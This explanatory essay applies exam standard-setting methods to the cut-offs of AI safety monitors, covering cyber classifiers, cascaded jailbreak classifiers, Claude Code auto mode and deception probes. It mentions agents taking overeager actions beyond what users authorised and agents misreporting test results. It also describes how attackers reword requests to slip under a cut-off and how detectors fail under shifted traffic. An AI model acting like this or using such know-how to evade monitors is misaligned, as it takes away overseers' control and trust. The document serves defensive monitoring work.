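Kane (1994), in *Validating the Performance Standards Associated With Passing Scores*, asks what evidence would justify a pass mark if there is no true value to compare it with. Anyone who uses a pass mark assumes that people who score above it are likely to meet the written performance standard and people below it are not, and that the standard is reasonable for the decision. Evidence for both assumptions can come from how well the procedure suits its purpose, how consistent the results are, and how they compare with something outside the test.

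Kane answered Glass in The Bar Examiner (2002), a magazine about licensing exams for lawyers. A lifeguard must be able to swim out and bring back an unconscious person. People may disagree about the distance, but only within limits set by the job. Nothing comparable determines how much mathematics a school-leaver needs, because a future physicist needs calculus and many people manage with arithmetic. Kane therefore thinks Glass was wrong to reject all standards but right that many of them lack a foundation.

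He also considers an imprecise pass mark a less serious problem than a vague standard. A board can tolerate some uncertainty about the pass mark if the standard is clear, but with a vague standard it has no basis for setting even an approximate mark, however many judges it adds.

### How far methods and judges agree

Glass cited an experiment in which eight judges used two methods to set a pass mark for a 180-question professional exam. Ebel's method, which sorts questions by relevance and difficulty, required candidates to answer 69% of the questions correctly. Nedelsky's method, in which judges cross out the obviously wrong answers, required 46%. Glass estimated that 7% of candidates would pass under Ebel's mark and 63% under Nedelsky's.

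He had to assume that the average candidate answers half the questions correctly. If the average were 70%, with the same spread, about 53% would pass under Ebel's mark and 97% under Nedelsky's. The assumption determines which method looks absurd, but the pass rates differ by more than 40 percentage points either way.

Shepard cites a general surgery exam on which Nedelsky's method failed 23% of candidates and a version of Ebel's failed 46%. Ronald Hambleton, another specialist, argued that such differences are legitimate because the methods define competence differently. Shepard objects that school boards see only the word "competent" and can't tell which definition the method used. The committee behind a US licensing exam for landscape architects exploited the difference by switching from Angoff's method to Nedelsky's to get the higher pass rates that state boards expected. A developer does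 much the same by trying Youden's index and then the highest F1, and keeping whichever gives a convenient number of alarms.

*A Meta-Analytic Assessment Of Empirical Differences In Standard Setting Procedures* (Bontempo, Marks and Karabatsos, 1998) summarises a 1989 review by Richard Jaeger of 32 exams for which researchers had tried more than one method of setting the pass mark. Jaeger divided the highest pass mark for each exam by the lowest, and the median ratio was about 1.5. This ratio can only exaggerate the difference between methods, because he always divided the higher mark by the lower, and even two panels using the same method would produce a ratio above 1.

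Bontempo and colleagues compared Angoff's method with others, using more than 90 pairs of pass marks from ten studies. The marks varied at least as much within a method as between methods, so the researchers suggest that boards could choose a method for its convenience. A more worrying possibility is that a second panel using the same method might set quite a different pass mark. The data can't settle the matter because many of the comparisons came from the same few studies and the statistical power was low.

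Individual judges can be fairly accurate about single questions. In *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, their probability estimates differed from a statistical model's by 0.10 to 0.14. If a judge's errors on 100 questions are independent and typically 0.12, they mostly cancel, and the total is off by about 1.2 marks, but if the judge is too demanding by 0.12 on every question, the total is off by 12 marks.

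Individual judges do lean towards leniency or strictness. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026), ten teachers at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates rated a 120-question exam after two hours of training. Their pass marks ranged from 59% to 81%. The students averaged 74.6%, with a standard deviation of 15. If their scores followed a bell curve, the most lenient teacher would have failed about 15% of them and the strictest about 67%.

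### The American national assessment

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students, and its standards have drawn criticism for decades. Glass describes an early attempt to set standards for citizenship and social studies, in which nine judges made more than 5,000 judgements in three days. Each judge made about 560, which leaves less than three minutes per judgement, assuming eight-hour days. For about half the questions, the judges would be satisfied only if more than 80% of students answered correctly. Students generally did worse than the judges wanted, and Glass asked whether the shortfall reflected badly on the schools or just showed how ambitious the judges were.

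In the 1990s NAEP began reporting how many students reached its Basic, Proficient and Advanced levels, with cut-offs based largely on Angoff-style ratings. A National Academy of Education panel that included Shepard objected in 1993 that judges could hardly estimate the probabilities these ratings required, and that the ratings implied different cut-offs for different types of question. In 1999 a National Research Council committee called the process "fundamentally flawed". Hambleton and other measurement specialists published a rebuttal in 2000.

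The National Academies evaluated the levels again in 2017 and found the original procedures well documented and in line with what specialists knew at the time, although the judges' cut-offs had varied considerably. The evaluation committee asked for checks that the questions, written descriptions and cut-offs still matched. It did not call for new cut-offs, partly because people had used the existing ones to follow trends for 24 years.

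So a poorly justified cut-off can become useful because it stays fixed. Keeping a monitor's cut-off fixed likewise makes alarm rates from different months easier to compare. But it also gives attackers more time to learn where the cut-off is, a problem NAEP doesn't have.

### Language models on the panel

Kassab and colleagues also gave five language models the medical exam, with the same instructions and data on students' past grades that the teachers had. The models set a pass mark of 68.9%, and the teachers set one of 69.1%. After the researchers lowered both marks by one standard error of measurement to allow for bad luck, the same 52 of 73 students passed under each.

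The identical results are weaker evidence than they seem, because no student could have scored between the two lowered marks, 64.48% and 64.67%. On a 120-question exam, 77 correct answers give 64.17% and 78 give 65%. The agreement between the averages is more informative, though the grades could have pulled models and teachers towards the same number.

The models agreed with each other more closely than the teachers did, and their pass marks ranged from 66% to 72%. By a measure much like the standard error, the uncertainty in the pass mark was 1.3 percentage points for five models and 2.3 for ten teachers. The models' ratings also followed the questions' actual difficulty somewhat better (a correlation of 0.55, against 0.44 for the teachers), but difficulty for all students is not quite what judges are supposed to estimate. Kassab and colleagues warn that the models may agree because they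 have similar training data, and the 1.3 points would not include an error that all five share. The researchers also ran each model only once.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found much larger disagreements when language models graded student essays. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the strictest and most lenient of 12 models were 219 points apart. On another set of essays, the models' average grades spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. The correlations didn't reveal this, since they were all between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation, like AUROC, stays the same when a judge adds 100 points to every grade.

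The same audit compared different versions of a model in five cases, and strictness shifted every time, by as much as 133 points. Anyone using a panel of language models therefore needs to record each model's exact version. Kassab and colleagues' paper leaves one version unclear, calling the model GPT-5.2 in the results and GPT-5.4 in the methods.

### A panel for a cyber monitor

To set a cut-off for a monitor in the same way, a developer would start with written descriptions of what should raise an alarm. Anthropic has published some for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5:

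| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
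| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

In Kane's terms, the performance standard is the boundary between low-risk and high-risk dual use. Because of the safety margin, the classifiers also stop many low-risk requests and some benign ones.

The contrasting groups method suits this case. Suppose security experts, without seeing the monitor's scores, classify requests as benign, low-risk, high-risk or prohibited until they have 100 of each. The scores in each category follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The experts want to block high-risk and prohibited requests. The combined curve for those 200 requests crosses the combined curve for the other 200 at 1.5. This is the cut-off if wrongly blocking a request is as bad as wrongly allowing one and live traffic has the same mix of categories.

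Live traffic won't have that mix. Suppose 10,000 real cyber requests include 9,000 benign, 900 low-risk, 90 high-risk and 10 prohibited ones. Weighting the curves by these numbers makes them cross at 3.78. Livingston and Zieky's *A Comparative Study of Standard-Setting Methods* found the same problem in schools. The contrasting groups method agreed with the borderline group method only when judges classified about equal numbers of students as masters and non-masters.

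The table shows the share of each category that three cut-offs would block, and the cost ratio at which each cut-off would be right for live traffic.

| Cut-off | Benign | Low-risk | High-risk | Prohibited | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.78 | under 0.01% | 0.3% | 4% | 22% | 1 |
| 1.50 | 7% | 31% | 69% | 93% | 45 |
| 0.50 | 31% | 69% | 93% | 99% | about 295 |

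A panel that used the crossing in its own balanced sample, without deciding how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, would be treating a miss as 45 times as bad. Among the 10,000 requests, lowering the cut-off from 1.5 to 0.5 as a safety margin would stop about 22 more that the experts want blocked and about 2,500 more that they would allow. The calculation counts a missed ransomware request and a missed penetration test as equally bad, which a real panel would probably want to change.

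The cut-off also depends on how strict the experts are. Shepard gives the example of judges who classify doubtful students as non-masters, which raises the pass mark. For the monitor, experts who also wanted to block half of the low-risk requests would lower the crossing in the balanced sample from 1.5 to 0.9, so the monitor would block 18% of benign requests instead of 7%.

If ten experts worked separately and their individual cut-offs had a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average would be 0.16. With the cut-off moved by up to 0.16 in either direction, the monitor would block between 5% and 9% of benign requests. A developer could publish that range alongside the cut-off, as testing bodies do.

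A cheaper procedure borrows from the Bookmark method. The developer sorts real requests by score, and each expert reads upwards from the lowest and marks the point where blocking becomes justified. This works if the score measures how serious a request is, because the requests then get steadily worse, but it works badly if the score mainly measures how likely a request is to be harmful. At a score of 1.5 in the live traffic above, only one request in 46 belongs in the riskier categories. The expert would see a long run of ordinary requests with an occasional bad one, and would have to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to catch it. Reading more requests wouldn't settle that, so it would be better to ask the expert directly.

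### Where monitors differ from exams

A candidate's answers usually contain what an examiner needs to judge them, but a request to a model often doesn't show whether it is harmful. Anthropic points out that legitimate high-risk work differs from an attack in who is doing it and with what authorisation. A hired tester and a thief can send identical requests for an exploit, and experts who read only the text may agree perfectly that both are high-risk without knowing which one is harmful.

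One part of Anthropic's standard is also designed to change as other models improve. The company wants to block the discovery of software flaws that other widely available models can't find. When a competitor releases a better model, it can find some of those flaws, so requests to find them belong in the low-risk category. Experts would then have to reclassify the requests, even if neither Fable 5 nor its users had changed.

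Deception is harder to describe in writing than cyber misuse. An agent that reports passing tests when the tests failed may have lied or misread the output, and the transcript can look the same either way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that developers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are not enough by themselves. If that is right, a panel could agree on a cut-off for a deception probe and still not know what the cut-off separates. This is an example of Kane's vague standard, which a larger panel would not fix.

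People disagree about harm as well. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a collection of questions and model answers, Ji, Liu and colleagues report that labellers agreed about 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only about 61% of the time when ranking answers by harmlessness. The Bookmark procedure needs experts to judge degrees of harm, so such disagreement may affect it more than a method that only divides answers into two groups.

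Labelling mistakes matter far more when harmful cases are rare. Suppose experts label a random sample from the invented service, where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. They recognise every harmful conversation but wrongly call 1% of the harmless ones harmful. About 99% of the conversations they label harmful would then be harmless. If their mistakes were unrelated to the monitor's score, a monitor that catches 75% of harmful conversations at a 1% false-positive rate would appear to catch less than 2%. Requiring two experts to agree would make about half of the labelled group harmful, but only if their mistakes were independent, and ambiguous conversations tend to mislead both.

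Developers can avoid labelling huge random samples by using the harmful conversations they already know about. But they may know about most of these because the monitor caught them, whereas an exam board also has the answer sheets of candidates who failed. Suppose the invented service's cut-off is 2.33 and experts see only harmful conversations that scored above it. A new cut-off that catches 90% of these would be 2.55, which would catch 67% of all harmful conversations. Repeating this with the cases caught at 2.55 would lower detection to 61%, while the experts would still believe they were catching 90%.

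Attackers can also adapt to the cut-off by rewording a flagged request until its score falls, without making it any less dangerous. A student who knows the pass mark, by contrast, usually has to learn more to reach it, which is what the board wanted. A panel's labels cover the attacks in use when it met, so a developer who relies on them needs new attacks from testers trying to get past that particular cut-off.

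A developer could collect the external evidence Kane asks for, at least for cyber misuse. Security testers could take requests that score just below the cut-off, get the model's answers in a closed environment and try to complete an attack with them. If the answers helped them do things they couldn't do with other available tools, the cut-off would be too high, even if the experts had agreed closely on it.

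## Two cut-offs, staged checks and ranked review

A service that keeps its monitor's scores, instead of reducing them to yes or no, can treat borderline cases differently from clear ones. The simplest way is to set two cut-offs, allow cases that score below the lower one, block those that score above the higher one and review the rest.

### The reject rule

The lowest-cost rule compared the average cost of letting a conversation through, qM, with that of blocking it, (1 − q)A. Now add a third choice, a review that costs R, and suppose for now that it always reaches the right answer. Reviewing is the cheapest of the three when

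R/M < q < 1 − R/A

This is a version of the reject rule that Chow (1970) worked out for pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, where "reject" means to decline to decide, not to block. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general principle, which is to decline whenever the best available answer has a higher expected loss than declining.

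If either error carries a loss of 1 and a review carries a loss of 0.2, the review band runs from 20% to 80%. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that there is no need to distinguish a probability of 88% from one of 96%, because both are above the band. A developer therefore only has to find the two scores at which the probability crosses 20% and 80%, which is easier than converting every score into an accurate probability.

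In the invented service, a miss is again as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and a review is a tenth as bad as one false alarm. The review band then runs from a 0.01% to a 90% chance of harm, which corresponds to scores from 1.50 to 5.30. Only about one harmful conversation a day scores above 5.30. When harm is this rare, nearly every block should follow a review.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If a review catches a share d of harmful cases and wrongly blocks a share f of harmless ones, the edges become

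lower edge = (R + fA) / (dM + fA)

upper edge = ((1 − f)A − R) / ((1 − f)A + (1 − d)M)

| Invented service | Review band | Reviews per day | Harmful let through | Daily loss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, no review | None (cut-off 2.27) | 0 | 23 | 34,900 |
| Perfect review | 1.50 to 5.30 | 66,900 | 7 | 13,400 |
| Review that catches 90% and wrongly blocks 5% | 1.67 to 2.98 | 46,100 | 13 | 21,500 |

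The upper cut-off falls from 5.30 to 2.98 because the reviewer misses one harmful conversation in ten. Each miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, so once the chance that a conversation is harmful exceeds 0.84%, blocking it without review is better.

Reviewing a harmful conversation can also do more damage than reviewing a harmless one, because the attack may continue while the reviewer reads. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas that allow for this. If half the harm happens before the review ends, however accurate the review is, the band shrinks to scores between 1.73 and 2.46. Holding the reply until the review is over avoids the problem but makes harmless users wait.

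Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) derives thresholds for tuberculosis in patients with HIV from doctors' decisions about hypothetical cases. For a stable outpatient, testing is worthwhile when the probability of disease is between 6.2% and 96%. For an unstable inpatient, for whom a missed case is more dangerous, the range is 0.08% to 23%, and doctors should treat without testing above 23%.

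A middle band only helps with cases that are ambiguous to the monitor. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these from novel cases, which differ so much from the training data that the model's answer is unreliable. A probe could give an attack in an unfamiliar format a very low score, and the service would let it through without review. To catch such cases, the service needs a separate check of how unusual the input is.

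### The arithmetic of two stages

If each reviewer handles 96 conversations a day, the perfect-review design would need about 700 reviewers. Review this cheap and frequent has to be automatic. In a staged system, or cascade, a monitor that uses little compute scores everything against a low cut-off and passes suspicious cases to a monitor that uses more.

If the service blocks only conversations that both stages flag, the combined detection rate is the share of harmful conversations that the first stage flags, multiplied by the share of those that the second stage also flags. False positive rates combine in the same way. The first cut-off has to be low because the second stage can't catch harmful conversations that the first stage missed.

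Suppose each stage separates harmful from harmless conversations as well as the invented service's monitor does. The first stage has a cut-off of 1.64, which gives 5% false positives and 91% detection. The second has a cut-off of 2.33, which gives 1% false positives and 75% detection. Multiplying the two stages' rates gives the correct combined rates only if the two monitors make independent errors.

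| Correlation between the two scores | Combined false-positive rate | Combined detection rate | One monitor at that false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 68% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.36% | 71% | 62% |
| 1 | 1% | 75% | 75% |

Two monitors trained on similar data will often give high scores to the same harmless chemistry homework. With a correlation of 0.5, measured separately within harmless and harmful conversations, the service gets about 3,600 false alarms a day instead of the 500 predicted by multiplying the monitors' false-positive rates. As with rules that combine message scores, the false-positive rate has to be measured on the complete system.

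The saving in computation is easier to predict. If the first stage uses c₁ units of computation per conversation and passes a share e of conversations to the second, which uses c₂ units on each, the average per conversation is c₁ + e × c₂. When e is small enough, the first stage accounts for most of the computation.

### Probes followed by language models

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tested a cascade for detecting conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The cascade sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. This typically matched a language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute, but no combination beat the strongest model,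 Llama-3.3-70B, alone.

Looking near the median made sense in the test because half of the cases were high-stakes. In the invented service, the tenth of traffic closest to the median contains about one harmful conversation every nine days, while the highest-scoring tenth contains 96 of the 100 that occur each day. The researchers advise against routing cases near the median in a real deployment.

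Kramár and colleagues used two cut-offs for their cyberattack monitor. The probe alone classified cases with very low or very high scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model, classified the rest. The error was lowest when about 8% of cases went to Flash, and even a combination that cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone had a lower error than Flash. Sending more than about 8% of cases to Flash raised the error, which suggests that the probe was more accurate than Flash on cases with extreme scores. However, the error bars are wide, and they overlap for most of the designs.

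### Constitutional Classifiers before and after staging

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four generations of Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. Testers tried to extract answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computation, relative to the earlier system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live queries refused |
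|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small model then larger model | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Introducing two stages reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 and left refusals and the rate of vulnerabilities almost unchanged. A more efficient version of the large classifier accounted for a factor of three by itself. The small model needed about a third as much computation as the large one, but it had to read everything and passed on only about 10% of traffic, so it used 77% of the total. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost no computation gave a further eightfold reduction.

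The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refuses 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated cases. The second stage adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's, both taken before conversion to probabilities, and applies a cut-off to the sum. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

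The evidence that the last system is also the most robust is weak. If it had been as vulnerable as the one before it, there would still have been about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The systems also guarded different Claude models. No tester in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got full answers to all eight questions on the small-then-large system, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

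Most of the apparent drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% has causes other than staging, such as different cut-offs and traffic, and counting queries instead of conversations. The "earlier system" in the table refused only 0.073% of queries before any staging. The 0.38% figure is from the original *Constitutional Classifiers* study and was an increase measured on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

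### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before running commands or changing files, and users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that makes these decisions instead. Reading files and editing the project's own code need no check. For every other action, a language model outputs a single token, yes or no, for whether to block it, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the output is yes, the same model processes the same text again and generates reasoning before its final answer.

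| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action, such as deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up, goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage removed 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, using the second stage is worthwhile as long as a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm.

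The 17% in that calculation comes from only nine misses among 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had consented to, so a stricter cut-off on danger would not fix them.

Whether 17% is acceptable depends on how well people do the same job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. That could help explain their low overall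 rate, but it less easily explains the decline within a session.

Users turn down about 3% of ordinary requests. If the invented service's reviewers likewise blocked 3% of harmless conversations and caught 13.6% of harmful ones, the reject rule would give a review band from 2.25 to 2.27. Such reviewers would be almost useless, so the service might as well have a single cut-off.

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier with synthetic examples. After changes to the classifier, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't report a corresponding false-positive rate, so part of the gain may have come from blocking more.

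### Reviewing the highest scores first

A service with human reviewers can rank cases by score and have the reviewers work down the list until their time runs out. This fixes the workload and lets the cut-off vary. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) similarly chooses two cut-offs by limiting the share of each class that goes to review. An organisation can match these limits to its staff and budget without estimating any costs. The same approach works for automatic checks, since escalating the top 5% of scores fixes the computing bill.

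The drawback appears when attacks suddenly become more common. Suppose the invented service has 11 reviewers, who together can read 1,056 conversations a day, and traffic stays at 1,000,000.

| Harmful conversations per day | Score where reviewers stop | Harmful ones reviewed | Share of reviews that find harm | Alarms at a fixed cut-off of 3.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.09 | 46 (46%) | 4% | 1,050 |
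| 1,000 | 3.22 | 413 (41%) | 39% | 1,460 |
| 10,000 | 4.26 | 1,046 (10%) | 99% | 5,630 |

In the last row, nearly every conversation the reviewers open is harmful, but they miss nine-tenths of the harmful ones. The highest-ranked conversation they leave unread has a 97% chance of being harmful. A manager who looked only at precision would think the team was doing very well despite these misses.

A fixed cut-off wouldn't have solved the problem either, because it would have produced more than five days' work in one day, but the growing queue would have made the surge obvious. A service can keep ranked review and still detect a surge by also counting how many cases exceed a fixed score. In the second row that count rises by about 40%, far more than chance would explain, while the score where reviewers stop hardly moves. The service could then call in more reviewers or temporarily block the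 highest-scoring cases automatically.

Ranking by score alone also treats all harmful cases as equally serious and equally quick to read. When cases differ, reviewers prevent more harm by ranking them by the probability of harm, multiplied by its seriousness and divided by the reading time. An attacker might also send many alarming but harmless requests to use up reviewers' time, so it is sensible to limit how many cases from one account can enter the queue.

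### Responses milder than a block

A service can also vary what it does at each score. Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model is one example. Suppose that in the invented service a weaker model's answer costs a harmless user a fifth as much as a block, and prevents 80% of the harm when the user is an attacker. The lowest-cost policy, with no reviewers, is then:

| Score | Response | Cost to a harmless user | Harm prevented |
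|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.81 | Normal answer | 0 | 0% |
| 1.81 to 2.73 | Weaker model | 0.2 | 80% |
| Above 2.73 | Block | 1 | 100% |

The daily loss, measured in false alarms, falls from 34,900 with a single block to about 26,800. Each cut-off is set by comparing the responses on either side of it. The stronger response is worthwhile when the odds of harm exceed the ratio of the extra burden on a harmless user to the extra harm prevented.

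A milder response is only useful if the share of the harm it prevents is larger than the share of a block's downsides it keeps. Switching to a weaker model would fail this test if that model could answer the dangerous question almost as well. A warning barely inconveniences harmless users, so it may pass even if it deters few attackers. A delay prevents harm only if something happens in the meantime, such as a review.

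When a probe in auto mode finds what looks like a planted instruction in a web page or file, the system adds a warning to the agent's context and lets the agent continue. When the classifier blocks an action, the system tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns the decision to the user. Anthropic argues that this makes false alarms tolerable, since each usually leads to only one retry. If every false alarm ended the session, and errors were independent, a 0.4% false-alarm rate would end 55% of harmless sessions with 200 checked actions.

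Graded responses give attackers more information than a plain block, which reveals only whether a request scored above or below one cut-off. If a weaker model answers requests that score between two cut-offs, an attacker can tell that a new wording has lowered the score even before a request reaches the full model.

A second chance may be too lenient for actions that risk the worst outcomes. Anthropic has since added "hard denies" to auto mode for actions such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside server. The classifier is designed never to approve these actions, so a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

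## When the traffic changes

Each cut-off described so far is set on one collection of conversations and then applied to others. If the new conversations differ from the old ones (distribution shift), an unchanged cut-off can stop working as intended. In Gao's audit, for example, monitors with a 10% false-alarm budget flagged about 20% of harmless AgentDojo cases.

### What a shift does to a fixed cut-off

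The damage depends on which conversations have changed. Suppose the invented service leaves its cut-off at 2.33. The last column shows where the cut-off should be if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms:

| Change | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Precision | Alarms per day | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.7% | 10,075 | 2.27 |
| Harmless scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 75% | 0.2% | 34,000 | 2.67 |
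| Harmful scores fall by 0.5 | 1% | 57% | 0.6% | 10,057 | 2.17 |
| Ten times as many harmful conversations | 1% | 75% | 7% | 10,740 | 1.50 |

A new harmless use, such as a course that sends thousands of security students to the service, can raise the false-positive rate, and a new kind of attack can lower the detection rate. If attacks become more common but the traffic is otherwise unchanged, both rates stay the same, but precision rises and the best cut-off falls because a given score means a higher chance of harm.

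The fall in detection is the hardest of these changes to notice because it removes 18 alarms a day, while chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 100.

When harmless scores rise, the false-positive rate grows by a larger factor at a stricter cut-off. The same rise of 0.5 increases a rate of 0.1% to 0.48% (4.8 times) and a rate of 0.01% to 0.064% (6.4 times).

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the name label shift for a change in the base rate alone. Harmful and harmless cases look the same as before, but their proportions differ. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, as when users ask more chemistry questions at exam time, but any particular input is as likely to be harmful as it was. A remedy for one can fail under the other. During a pneumonia epidemic, for example, a doctor who knows only that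 a patient has a cough would be wrong to assume covariate shift, because a cough is now more likely to mean pneumonia.

### From curated prompts to real users

Developers often set cut-offs on tidy public collections of instructions, which differ from what people type into a chatbot. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured how this difference affects five jailbreak detectors on four small open models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna). Four of the detectors read a model's internal signals: a linear probe; MTK, which compares each prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored examples; GradSafe, which compares gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model; and HiddenDetect, which looks for activations related to refusal. The fifth is a text baseline that measures perplexity, or how unexpected the wording is to a language model.

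The researchers set each cut-off to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the cut-offs to harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat collection and to twelve families of published jailbreaks. Finally, they reset the cut-offs using other ToxicChat prompts.

| Detector | False positives on real prompts, across four models | Attacks detected on Llama-2, curated cut-off | Attacks detected on Llama-2, reset cut-off |
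|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12–27% | 97% | 57% |
| Linear probe | 12–20% | 95% | 71% |
| GradSafe | 8–30% | 78% | 70% |
| HiddenDetect | 3–10% | 62% | 49% |
| Perplexity | 12–17% | 34% | 25% |

Much of the apparent detection therefore came from flagging far more than 5% of harmless prompts. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs exceeded the 5% target.

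With only 200 calibration prompts, some of the excess could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance could plausibly raise the measured rate to about 9%. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 rates are higher than that, and most combinations still exceeded the bound after a correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also reset MTK's cut-off on equally small samples of ToxicChat, and it raised fewer false alarms than the Dolly cut-off did, so the main problem was the difference between Dolly and ToxicChat. For MTK and the probe, part of that difference arises because their reference data also included Dolly prompts, so Dolly-like prompts got unusually low scores.

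Resetting brought MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but some attack families then nearly disappeared from its alarms:

| Attack family and model | AUROC | Detected at the reset cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| SAA, Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Zulu, Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN, Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| SAA, Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| DrAttack, Mistral | 0.928 | 12.4% |

If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would mean detecting more than 70% of SAA on Llama-2 at a 5.4% false positive rate. The actual SAA scores cluster just below the cut-off, so allowing 7.6% false positives would have caught all of them.

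This was not unique to MTK. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, there was at least one sizeable attack family where AUROC was at least 0.85 but the detector caught less than 20% of attacks. At a 1% false-positive target, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average across the families. At the same target, the perplexity baseline caught every SAA prompt on three of the models but averaged no more than about 17% across the families.

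Updating a detector to catch an attack it missed can also make it worse at detecting other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious examples with ones resembling SAA and reset the cut-off. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 44% to 32% and average detection of the other families from 47% to 10%.

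The attackers in this study did not adapt to the detectors, so a determined opponent would probably evade them more often. The detection rates also count attack prompts, whether or not the model would have given a harmful answer. In a manual check of 40 answers that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, only three contained actionable harm.

### Deception probes on new datasets

Resetting a cut-off can restore the false-positive rate, but it cannot improve how well a probe ranks deceptive responses above honest ones. Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard deception probe's design on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and found an average AUROC of 0.689. On MASK honesty benchmark questions that the model knew the answers to, the AUROC was 0.374, so honest responses usually scored higher than deceptive ones. Reversing the score would help there, but a developer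 would need labelled examples to know when to reverse it.

The researchers also trained probes with many other pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. The best single probe had an average AUROC of 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because they chose the probes after seeing the results. If scores for honest and deceptive responses follow bell curves of equal width, even an AUROC of 0.797 means detecting only about 12% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate.

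The activations contain the information needed to detect deception. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each of ten datasets and tested it on the rest of the same dataset, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of them. But a probe fitted to one kind of deception often misses another.

A change in style alone can make a probe fail. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a 2026 study of Gemma 3 models, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles restored the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles the probes had not seen. However, the probes still transferred poorly between domains.

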